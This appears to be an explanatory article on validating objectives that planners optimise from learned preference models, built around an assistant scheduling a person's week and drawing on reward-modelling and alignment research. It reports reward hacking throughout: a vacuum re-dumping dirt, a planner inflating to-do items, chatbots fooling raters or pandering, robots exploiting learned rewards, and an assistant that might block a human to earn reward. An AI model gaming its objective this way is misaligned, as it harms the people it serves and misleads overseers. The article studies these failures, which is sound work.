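# Validating the objective a planning system optimises from a learned model of human preferences

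## What does it mean to validate an objective before a planner optimises it?

A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and scoring the predictions. An engineer can write down the score for route-finding software as minutes of travel, for a chess program as a won game, and for the controllers of many chemical plants as distance from a target temperature. Nobody can write down the score for a task whose success depends on what a particular person wants. Developers can instead train a model on records of that person's choices and have the planner maximise the model's score. Validating this objective means finding out, before the planner acts on it, whether the outcomes the model scores highly are ones the person would value.

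For example, an assistant might plan each week for a person named Ruth. It can read her calendar, messages and to-do list, and every Sunday it books meetings, moves appointments and answers invitations for the days ahead. It has three parts. A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. For example, if the dentist moves to Thursday at four, Ruth reaches the school at five. A *preference model*, which the developers trained on Ruth's past choices between pairs of weeks, scores each predicted week. A *search* procedure tries out many possible weeks on the world model and keeps the one with the highest score. The *objective* is the quantity the search maximises, here the preference model's score.

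Planners with these parts already exist on a small scale. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated racing car. Its world model learns from recordings of earlier drives. A person then drives around inside that learned simulator, compares pairs of clips from those drives and says which they prefer. A second model learns from these answers to score each step of driving. On the track, the system generates a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the highest total predicted score. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again from the car's new position.

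### Notation

- The state s is the situation at one step: Ruth's calendar, where she is, how much she has slept.
- An action a is something the planner can do in that state, such as moving the dentist to Thursday.
- A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.
- The return G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … adds up the rewards of successive steps. The reward r scores a single step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.
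- The regret of a policy is J(π⋆) − J(π). Here J(π) is the return that π earns on average in the real environment under the true reward function, and π⋆ is the policy with the highest J.

With γ = 0.9, three days with rewards of 2, 1 and 4 have a return of 2 + 0.9 + 3.24 = 6.14. If the best week open to Ruth would have been worth 10 to her and the assistant arranged one worth 7, the regret is 3. The calculation doesn't use the preference model's score for that week, which might have been 12.

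### From choices to a score

Ruth would struggle to put a number on a week, but she can usually tell which of two weeks she would rather have. The usual way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, from which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model. It assumes that every option has a score r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

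P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, so Ruth would choose week A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

In training, the developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. Suppose the model currently scores week A one point above week B. If Ruth chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if she chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all recorded pairs as small as it can. Where the options are sequences of steps, like the clips of driving, the sum of the step rewards replaces r(A), so a judgement of a whole clip yields a reward for each step in it.

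The resulting numbers are odd in a couple of respects that matter for validation. They have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every week's score changes none of the probabilities, so the model can rank two dreadful weeks correctly without giving any sign that both are dreadful. The unit is also an artefact. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, the formula follows if a person compares the two true scores with some random bias added, and the difference between the biases has a logistic distribution. Put a standard normal distribution in its place, which gives an older model due to Thurstone, and a difference of 1 means 84%. (Most of that gap is a matter of scale, since the standard logistic distribution is the wider of the two.)

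Designers' choices also affect the scores. Kazantzidis and colleagues ask people why they prefer a clip, and record a stronger preference when the reason is safety. In one of their examples, they record a choice made for safety as a 100% preference and any other choice as a 75% preference. Training on a 75% label pushes the score difference towards ln 3, about 1.1, while training on a 100% label pushes it up without limit. The weight the designers picked therefore partly determines how much worse a crash scores than a slow lap.

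### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verifying a system from validating it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sum up the first as "Did I build the system right?" and the second as "Did I build the right system?" Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, keep the same pair of questions and define validation as ensuring that both the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. To verify Ruth's assistant is to check that its search really does find the highest-scoring week. To validate its objective is to check that the highest-scoring week is a good week for Ruth. (Machine learning has a narrower use of the word, in which "validation data" are simply examples kept back from training.)

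A system can pass verification and still be useless. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the objective of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The robot works as specified, but the objective should have concerned the state of the floor. Ruth's assistant could go wrong in the same way if she had tended to prefer weeks in which she finished many items on her to-do list. A planner that can edit the list would break "do the tax return" into forty items to raise the week's score.

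A verification theorem cannot rule this out. In the general form given by Russell and colleagues, such a theorem shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The assumptions may be false of the real world, or the requirements may be wrong. No theorem of this form can establish that the requirements are right, because "desirable" has no independent formal definition to check them against. Progress on verification may even make a bad objective more harmful, because a thorough search will find the trick with the forty items, which a sloppy one might never find.

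### Where errors enter

The preference model may be wrong about weeks unlike those it learned from. Ruth compared ordinary weeks, in which seeing more friends went with a better week, so the model may still add points for a ninth dinner in seven days. Sometimes the data fit more than one objective. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway train saves several people and kills one. If in every training case either one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group, a reward function that only counts deaths agrees with one that forbids killing by intervention. More labels on such cases can't establish which one the person holds.

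The world model may make wrong predictions. If it learned travel times from August traffic, the assistant will schedule errands on opposite sides of town ten minutes apart, and the preference model will give a high score to a schedule that is impossible to follow. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) notes that an optimiser can exploit these errors, and that modules that pass their tests separately may still fail when they run together. Its example is an automated vehicle whose makers develop the trajectory forecaster separately from the controller that relies on it.

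An error in the link between what people choose and what they value is the most awkward kind, because a preference model can have it and still predict choices perfectly. Ruth accepts evening invitations that she would rather decline, because declining is embarrassing. A planner that optimises a model of her choices will fill her evenings with events she would rather skip. Song and colleagues mention a similar fault in chatbots, which can learn to pander to users' opinions when they are trained to give answers that users approve of. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes, among other things, that preferences never run in a circle, that a single number determines them, and that it makes no difference who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and adds that real data often violate them. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not fix any of these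 problems.

It is possible to separate some of these errors by arithmetic. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, study simulated robots that choose among candidate plans, and they measure how badly each plan turns out by its final task error q. They compare the plan that the planner chose, the truly best plan, and the plan that the same objective would have picked had the planner known every outcome in advance (the "informed" plan):

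q(chosen) − q(best) = (q(chosen) − q(informed)) + (q(informed) − q(best))

The first bracket is the loss due to the world model, and the second is the loss due to the objective. If the objective is learned from people, the second bracket would combine the loss from a faulty preference model with the loss from a faulty link between choices and values.

### Why the check comes first

Letting the assistant run and correcting the objective only when something goes wrong is risky, because optimisation favours plans whose value is overestimated. A plan can rank highly because it is good or because its estimate has a large error in its favour, and a planner that picks the highest-ranked plans will select both kinds. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every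 estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the simplest case, in which several options have equal true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The person is disappointed but has lost nothing, because all the options were equally good. Regret arises when the errors are larger for worse plans, as one should expect from a preference model trained on many ordinary weeks and very few strange ones.

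Suppose an ordinary week has a true value of 1 and the model scores it exactly. Strange weeks have a true value of 0, and their scores carry a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the search finds three strange weeks, the chance that at least one outscores the ordinary week is 40%. With ten it is 82%, and with a hundred it is practically certain, so Ruth loses a full point almost every time. The preference model is the same in all three cases and its scores are unbiased, so the loss becomes more likely only because a better search finds more strange weeks.

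An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount does no harm because it doesn't change their ranking. Lu and colleagues base their analysis on this and point out that a planner's final candidates tend to be nearly tied, so small differences in error determine which one it picks. If L plans are nearly tied and their errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected error in favour of the winner grows roughly like σ√(2 ln L). Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulling noisier estimates harder. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. For a preference model, this means knowing how large its errors are on plans that nobody has tried, and measuring those errors would itself be a large part of validation.

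An objective also needs checking before deployment because some plans can't be undone. Frequent replanning, as in the racing car, helps with errors in the world model. If the bus is late, the next plan starts from where Ruth actually is. Replanning doesn't correct the objective, because each new plan pursues the same score. The developers could ask Ruth for a verdict every Friday and retrain the preference model on it, which is probably good enough for grocery orders. But an assistant with access to her messages can also resign from her job on her behalf, or give up her place on a year-long waiting list for an operation, and Friday would be too late to correct either. Reddy and colleagues therefore correct the reward model before deployment, by constructing imagined behaviour that it scores highly and asking the user to label it.

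All such checks are difficult because nobody ever measures the true objective directly. Experiments can hide this difficulty. Lu and colleagues could compute both brackets of their formula because they ran each of 128 candidate plans in a simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues evaluated their system with a hand-written reward they had kept back, which gave +10 for each new patch of track and −1 for driving onto the grass or the kerb. Reddy and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users. We have no such reward function for Ruth. Her choices, her answers to questions and her opinion of the week on Friday evening are all evidence about what she values, but they depend on the same doubtful link between evidence and values as the training data. Her opinion on Friday also covers only the week she lived through, whereas regret depends on the best week she could have had instead.

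## How can an objective be taken from a learned model of people?

Developers need a rule that turns the evidence about Ruth into a number a planner can maximise. Researchers have proposed four, which differ in how much of Ruth the developers try to model. This affects which parts of the objective anyone can check.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The assistant described above gets its objective from a reward model, which learns only the scores that best fit Ruth's choices between weeks. The method assumes that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that she can judge a week from the description she sees. Developers can check the model by comparing its predictions with her answers on pairs of weeks left out of training, or on new pairs.

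Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, is built around a reward model of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes some faults that come from what the raters see. Training rewards responses that fool raters into approving of them. Raters also usually compare conversations that differ only in the last reply, which gives a chatbot little incentive to ask a clarifying question, because the better answer would come a turn later. Some actions are also hard to judge in isolation. In the building game used in the paper, more than half of a helper's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

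### Inverse reinforcement learning

A planner starts from a reward function and looks for good actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Ruth doesn't have to compare anything, because the data D are simply the states she was in and what she did there: (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), up to (sₙ, aₙ). Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward function R in light of these data:

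P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × π(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ, R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before anyone has watched Ruth. The term π(a | s, R) is a human model: the probability that a person with reward function R would take action a in state s. (The chance of each state following from the last also belongs in the product, but it cancels as long as it doesn't depend on R.) A common choice of human model is Boltzmann rationality:

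π(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return under R that Ruth can expect if she takes action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. She acts at random when β = 0 and nearly always takes the best action when β is large. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so a comparison can be treated as a choice between two actions.

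Suppose the assistant initially considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, an evening out is worth 1 more to Ruth than an evening at home, and under the other it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, a sociable Ruth accepts an invitation 73% of the time and a home-loving Ruth 27% of the time. Ruth accepts three of the four invitations she receives. The probability of that record is 0.73³ × 0.27 if she is sociable and 0.27³ × 0.73 if she is home-loving. The sociable reward function is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 88%.

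In a third candidate, Ruth prefers evenings at home by 1 but dislikes saying no by 2. This candidate predicts exactly the same acceptances as the sociable one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value however many invitations she gets.

This inference depends heavily on the human model, and a wrong model can produce a wrong reward function however much data there is. The calculation of Q also assumes that Ruth knows what her actions lead to. If she drives into roadworks that she hadn't heard about, and the assistant computes Q from its own traffic data, it will infer that she likes queues. Developers can check whether the model predicts her actions in new situations, but they can't check what it infers about values that her actions never reveal. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People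 care about much more than they can demonstrate through action, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

### Assistance games

A developer could take the single most probable reward function from the posterior and have the planner maximise it. In an assistance game, the planner, called the assistant, keeps the whole distribution and updates it while working. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is her action, a_R is the assistant's, and the parameters θ describe her goal. Only she knows θ. The assistant's belief about θ comes from the posterior above, with θ in place of R, and it favours actions with high expected reward under that belief.

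This can make asking worthwhile. Suppose the right decision about Thursday's dinner earns 1 and the wrong one −1, and the assistant assigns probability p to Ruth wanting to go. Booking the table earns 2p − 1 on average. Asking first ensures the right decision but loses 0.1 for using up some of her patience, so it earns 0.9. Booking without asking is therefore better only if p is above 95%. A planner that acted on its best guess would book at 60%.

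Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions. Both receive +1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. With ten block types on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

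The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network takes the history of the game and outputs a probability for each block type at each location, which is used as the belief about θ. It also outputs probabilities for the human's next action, a suggested action for the assistant, and an estimate of how well the rest of the game will go. A tree search then simulates assistant actions, samples the human's responses from the predictions, and averages the reward over the possible blueprints. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

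PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because its early blocks were mostly wrong and brought penalties. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

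All of this depends on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people building 18 houses, half of the houses alone and half with help from an experienced player. Two of the models were near-optimal builders trained with PPO and AlphaZero, which learn by playing for reward. Three more imitated the recorded actions, each trained on a different part of the data. The last three used piKL, which searches ahead for reward but stays close to what an imitation model would do. The penalty in the table is the average of −ln(probability the model gave the action) over the actions that real people took when building alone, so lower is better.

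| Human model | Penalty per action | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

A penalty of 1.89 means that the imitation model typically gave about 15% to what the person actually did. A penalty of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 or so actions. The PPO model was meant to approximate Boltzmann rationality, so this counts against the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, at least for people building houses. (A network is only an approximation to the formula, and a lower β might have fitted better.)

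To test which model produces the most helpful assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight and paired every assistant with every model for 100 games. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. So the imitation model, which best predicted single actions, was not the best model to train with. Its small errors seem to build up over a long game until its house is far behind a real person's. Keeping piKL closer to the imitation model would have made it more accurate, lowering the penalty to 1.91, but it would then have finished only 65% of a house in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues preferred the setting that matched the human pace.

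The comparison of how much the assistants helped used only simulated humans, including the piKL models. A further study tested an assistant trained with piKL on 16 real participants. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The piKL-trained assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. This is good evidence that it helps people, but the study did not test an assistant trained with the imitation model, so it does not show whether that assistant would have helped them less.

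An assistance game assumes that the person's true goal is among the candidate θ, and that the human model describes how she pursues it. Developers can test the human model against recorded actions, the system's belief against the true goal, and the whole system by how much it helps. Checking the belief is easy in Minecraft because the experimenters gave each participant a blueprint, but Ruth has no blueprint to check against. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as θ, one language model to play the user, and another to judge whether the task is done. Any errors in the simulated user or the judge would then carry over into training.

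### Finding values inside a world model

A world model that predicts Ruth's behaviour well must contain a good deal of information about her, possibly including what she wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, would extract the objective from there. It concerns a future system with a large world model and a separate search procedure, and a single person called the operator:

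1. Developers train the world model on predictive accuracy alone.
2. One program picks out the operator within the world model, and another, the "Agentometer", works out which policies the operator might be following.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns these policies into a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which scores sequences of the world model's internal states.
4. Once the distribution is good enough, the developers attach the search, which looks for actions that the inferred utility functions score highly.

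The third step needs a rule for judging how well a utility function U fits a policy. The proposal first measures how competent Ruth would be if U were her goal:

g(U) = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well as Ruth's by the standard of U)

It then weighs competence against simplicity. If K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, the simplest version of the rule is

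P(U) ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U))

Suppose that one random policy in 8 does as well as Ruth at attending as many events as possible, so g is 3. Only one in 1,024 does as well as she does at seeing close friends and being home by ten on school nights, so g is 10 for that goal. If the second goal takes 4 more bits to describe, its score is still higher by 7 − 4 = 3 bits, which makes it 8 times as probable. When Ruth oversleeps and misses a lunch with a friend, her g falls a little. A utility function with a special exception for that lunch would take extra bits to describe, so the rule tends to treat the missed lunch as a mistake. The proposal is meant to recover sensible goals in this way from people who often act irrationally.

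The measure of competence and much else come from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. It uses a mathematical theory to determine which programs are running in a given universe and which of them are agents. The AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then decides which of them are human and pursues a combination of those humans' utility functions. The AI would gain nothing by changing people after it is switched on, because it pursues only the utility functions they had before then. *Finding Goals in the World Model* keeps the measure of competence but drops most of the theory, and uses a classifier to find the operator.

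That makes the classifier's task hard. A thermostat pursues a very simple goal almost perfectly, and by the formula alone it might look like a better agent than Ruth. Nobody knows how to list the programs "running" inside a neural network either, and according to the proposal, it is unclear how to do so even in principle. The proposal's implementation was only a toy example, with very small sets of policies, environments and utility functions. Developers could at least try the procedure on artificial agents whose goals they had chosen. Whether it works for people depends on how close they come to maximising something. If they don't come close enough, according to the proposal, the result may be a simple utility function whose best outcomes the operator would reject.

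Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, presents a revised, still informal version of PreDCA, since renamed Computational Superimitation. Most inverse reinforcement learning aims to act about as well as the person it observes, while this version aims to pursue her goals much better than she can. Kosoy notes that the inference presumably becomes exact only as the person approaches perfect rationality, which would leave the AI nothing to improve. With anyone less rational, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of better planning. Kosoy's main answer is to give the AI more computing power than the person has. A conjecture that a perfectly optimal policy would determine its utility function, up to a kind of local equivalence, turned out to be false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy answers the objection that people don't have utility functions by arguing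 that anyone who calls an AI good or safe already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values.

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes taking the objective from a concept the AI has already learned, without inferring it from behaviour. An AI that has absorbed enough human language will have some internal concept of "human flourishing". The developers would find the neural activity that goes with this concept, for example by looking at what becomes active when somebody in a video says the words, and edit the system to give this activity a very high value. Byrnes assumes that a plan's value is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it, so plans that involve human flourishing would become attractive to the AI.

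In this case the concept needs checking, because the activity might stand for "a person saying the words *human flourishing*" rather than for human flourishing itself. Byrnes suggests studying when the activity occurs and what it connects to before relying on it. He prefers human flourishing as a target to "I am being helpful", because developers could identify the latter concept only by catching the AI being sincerely helpful, and a system pretending to be helpful would behave the same way. He also expects the concept of human flourishing to break up as the AI learns more, and says developers would have no control over what the AI then came to value. He calls the plan mediocre and doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

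### The pointers problem

If the developers have found a utility function or a concept, it still has to refer to the things Ruth cares about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as someone who picks the action a with the highest E[u(X) | a], where X is the set of variables in her own model of the world and the expectation is taken under that model. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that she infers them and never observes them directly. For example, Ruth wants her daughter to be happy at school. She doesn't merely want to believe it, and she may never find out for certain.

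Comparing weeks doesn't solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower if mass graves appear on the news but overlooks killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions only helps if they can predict what those actions would cause. Watching behaviour can also miss what people care about, because Ruth can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect.

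If the assistant plans with Ruth's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes, but if it plans with a better model, her utility function may depend on things that model doesn't contain. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Similarly, Ruth might refuse to fly on the thirteenth because she thinks it's unlucky, but a good model of aviation has no variable for luck. It's unclear what satisfying that preference would mean, and better predictions won't make it clearer.

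Wentworth replies that many concepts correspond to real patterns. Even an alien would notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides it into three claims: distant parts of the world affect each other through fairly simple summaries, many kinds of mind converge on using some of those summaries, and the summaries match concepts that people recognise. If that is right, a good world model will often contain something that matches Ruth's concept, although the developers would still have to find it.

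A theorem supports part of this. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, considers a variable that explains the connection between two parts of the world and can be inferred from either part alone. One example is the school that Ruth's daughter attends. You can infer it from either the morning drives or the emails, and once you know it, the drives give you roughly no more information about the emails. Suppose the assistant's model predicts the drives and emails as well as Ruth's model does, and explains their connection by some variable M. If M didn't determine the school, you could still learn the school from the drives, and so learn more about the emails than M gave you. But M explains the connection, so it must determine the school, and a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the two conditions on the variable are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a translation.

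The daughter's happiness doesn't meet these conditions. The drives and emails don't determine whether she is happy, so a model could predict both very well and contain nothing that corresponds to her happiness. Many of the things people value seem to be like this. A mind without a human body might also never need the concept of a chair, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "A good week for Ruth" is probably closer to this kind of concept than to the concept of a tree.

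Tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis have not yet covered people's values. *Natural Latents* offers a proof but does not measure what anyone cares about, and *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, which outlines Wentworth's research programme, still treats natural abstraction as the main bottleneck for finding a target among an AI's internal concepts. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), a newcomer to the subject complained that it had too few worked examples and too much hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples it did have. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject.

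## Why is a high score on held-out data not enough?

Testing a preference model on comparisons left out of its training shows how well the model does on typical weeks. But a planner picks the week the model scores highest, and the test may contain few or no weeks like it.

### An example with three plans

Suppose Ruth can have only three kinds of week, and that we somehow know the true value of each.

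| Kind of week | Share of the data | True value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Crowded | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sleepless | 0.1% | 0 | 1.01 |

The model scores ordinary and crowded weeks exactly right but is badly wrong about the sleepless week. Its mean error is 0.001 × 1.01, or about 0.001. If a tester draws random pairs of weeks and keeps those in which the two weeks differ, 99.6% of them pair an ordinary week with a crowded one, and the model ranks all of these correctly. The planner still gives Ruth the sleepless week, because its score of 1.01 is the highest. The regret is 1, the whole range of values.

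A larger test might not reveal the problem. A tester who draws 1,000 weeks has a 37% chance of seeing no sleepless weeks. Otherwise, the tester will usually see only one or two, which look like noise in a sample that size.

### When a small error guarantees a small regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch, where the reward model has low error on the data but the policy that optimises it has high regret. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards over the data distribution. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L.

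They prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee a low regret. For a simple list of plans the argument is short. Let D(x) be plan x's share of the data and e(x) the size of the model's error on it, so that the mean error ε is the sum of D(x)e(x) over all plans. The planner picks a plan x̂ over the best plan x⋆ only if x̂ scores at least as high, so the errors on these two plans must make up for the true difference between them:

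regret = R(x⋆) − R(x̂) ≤ e(x⋆) + e(x̂) ≤ ε / D_min

D_min is the smallest share that any plan has. In Ruth's case it is 0.001, so the bound is 1.01, which is no help because regret can't exceed 1. If the mean error had been below 0.001, the model could not have scored the sleepless week above the ordinary one.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a mismatch can occur. In the example, if only one week in a million were sleepless, a mean error of about 0.000001 would be enough to hide the problem. Real planners also have far more than three options. Thirty yes-or-no decisions make over a billion different weeks, so even data spread evenly across them would give each week a share of less than a billionth. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the formula would then require a mean error below about 10⁻¹⁰.

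D_min is a crude measure of coverage. Another 100,000 weeks from the same source would not change D_min. If the developers instead made sleepless weeks 10% of the test data, the same model would have a mean error of about 0.1, which the tester would notice. So how the developers sample the test data can matter more than how much they collect, but to sample well they need some idea of which unusual weeks the planner will find.

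This is a worst-case result, because it allows the model to be wrong about any plan in any way. Trained models generalise, so one that has learned from ordinary weeks that short nights are bad may well give a low score to a week with no sleep, even if its training data included no such week. The theorem shows that a good test result is no guarantee, but not how often trained models fail in this way.

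### What regularisation changes

Developers often try to keep the planner close to behaviour that the data cover. The usual method, which is standard in training chatbots, subtracts a penalty from the objective: a weight λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices differ from those of a reference policy. The best policy then picks plan x with a probability proportional to

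π_ref(x) × e^(R̂(x)/λ)

where R̂ is the learned score and π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy picks Ruth's weeks in the same proportions as the data, which gives her an average value of 0.80. With λ = 0.1, the regularised planner chooses the sleepless week only 0.18% of the time, and the average value rises to 0.996. In this case the penalty solves the problem.

Suppose the model scores the sleepless week at 2 instead of 1.01. The mean error is still only 0.002 and the accuracy on pairs hasn't changed, but the planner chooses the sleepless week 97% of the time. Raising λ to 1 reduces this to 0.3%, but it also removes most of the benefit of planning, because the average value is then 0.85, barely better than copying the data.

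Rare plans are the hardest to guard against. With λ = 0.1, a week that the reference policy picks once in a thousand becomes as likely as the ordinary week if its score is 0.64 higher. A week that it picks once in a million needs a score 1.33 higher. The rarer week therefore needs only about twice the overestimate, but it has a thousandth of the weight in the mean error. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that similar mismatches can still occur under regularisation.

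### Reward models that tested well and trained bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained models do fail like this. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known true reward, made it act at random some of the time to get recordings of varying quality, and labelled pairs of recordings by true reward. They then trained a reward model on 52,326 such pairs. Only 324 recordings are needed to make that many pairs, so the data was less varied than the number suggests. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

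| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the policies doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the learned reward function gave the bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so training did produce a policy that scored highly on the learned reward.

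In most recordings of the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the patient's head. On the recordings, this gave much the same results as rewarding closeness. The test recordings were collected the same way and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the error. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot arm learned to spin much faster than it ever had in the data.

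*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for this kind of error and compares it with a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. In another feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included the food, but only 4% when it didn't, because the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the mouth. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, and performance got even worse. The penalty relied on another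 learned model, which the policy could also exploit.

Tien and colleagues picked these tasks because they show the problem, and they used small networks and computed labels, so we can't infer from the experiments how common such failures are. But the results show that over 50,000 comparisons and 97% accuracy are not enough to rule one out.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a bad teacher

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap matters when developers use the scores to train a policy. The usual training methods for chatbots, called policy gradient methods, make outputs more likely if they score above the policy's current average and less likely if they score below it. If all the outputs the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score, each training step changes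 the policy very little.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, the variance of the score over outputs drawn from the policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to propose either of two weeks. If they score 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, it is 0.000025, although the ranking is the same. The lower bound on the time needed to improve the true reward by a given amount is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it is about 22 times as high in the second case.

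They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains it fast. The inaccurate model can do this by giving one good output a much higher score than everything else. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output. Because reward variance depends on what the policy tends to produce, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

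To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own outputs and comparisons between outputs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

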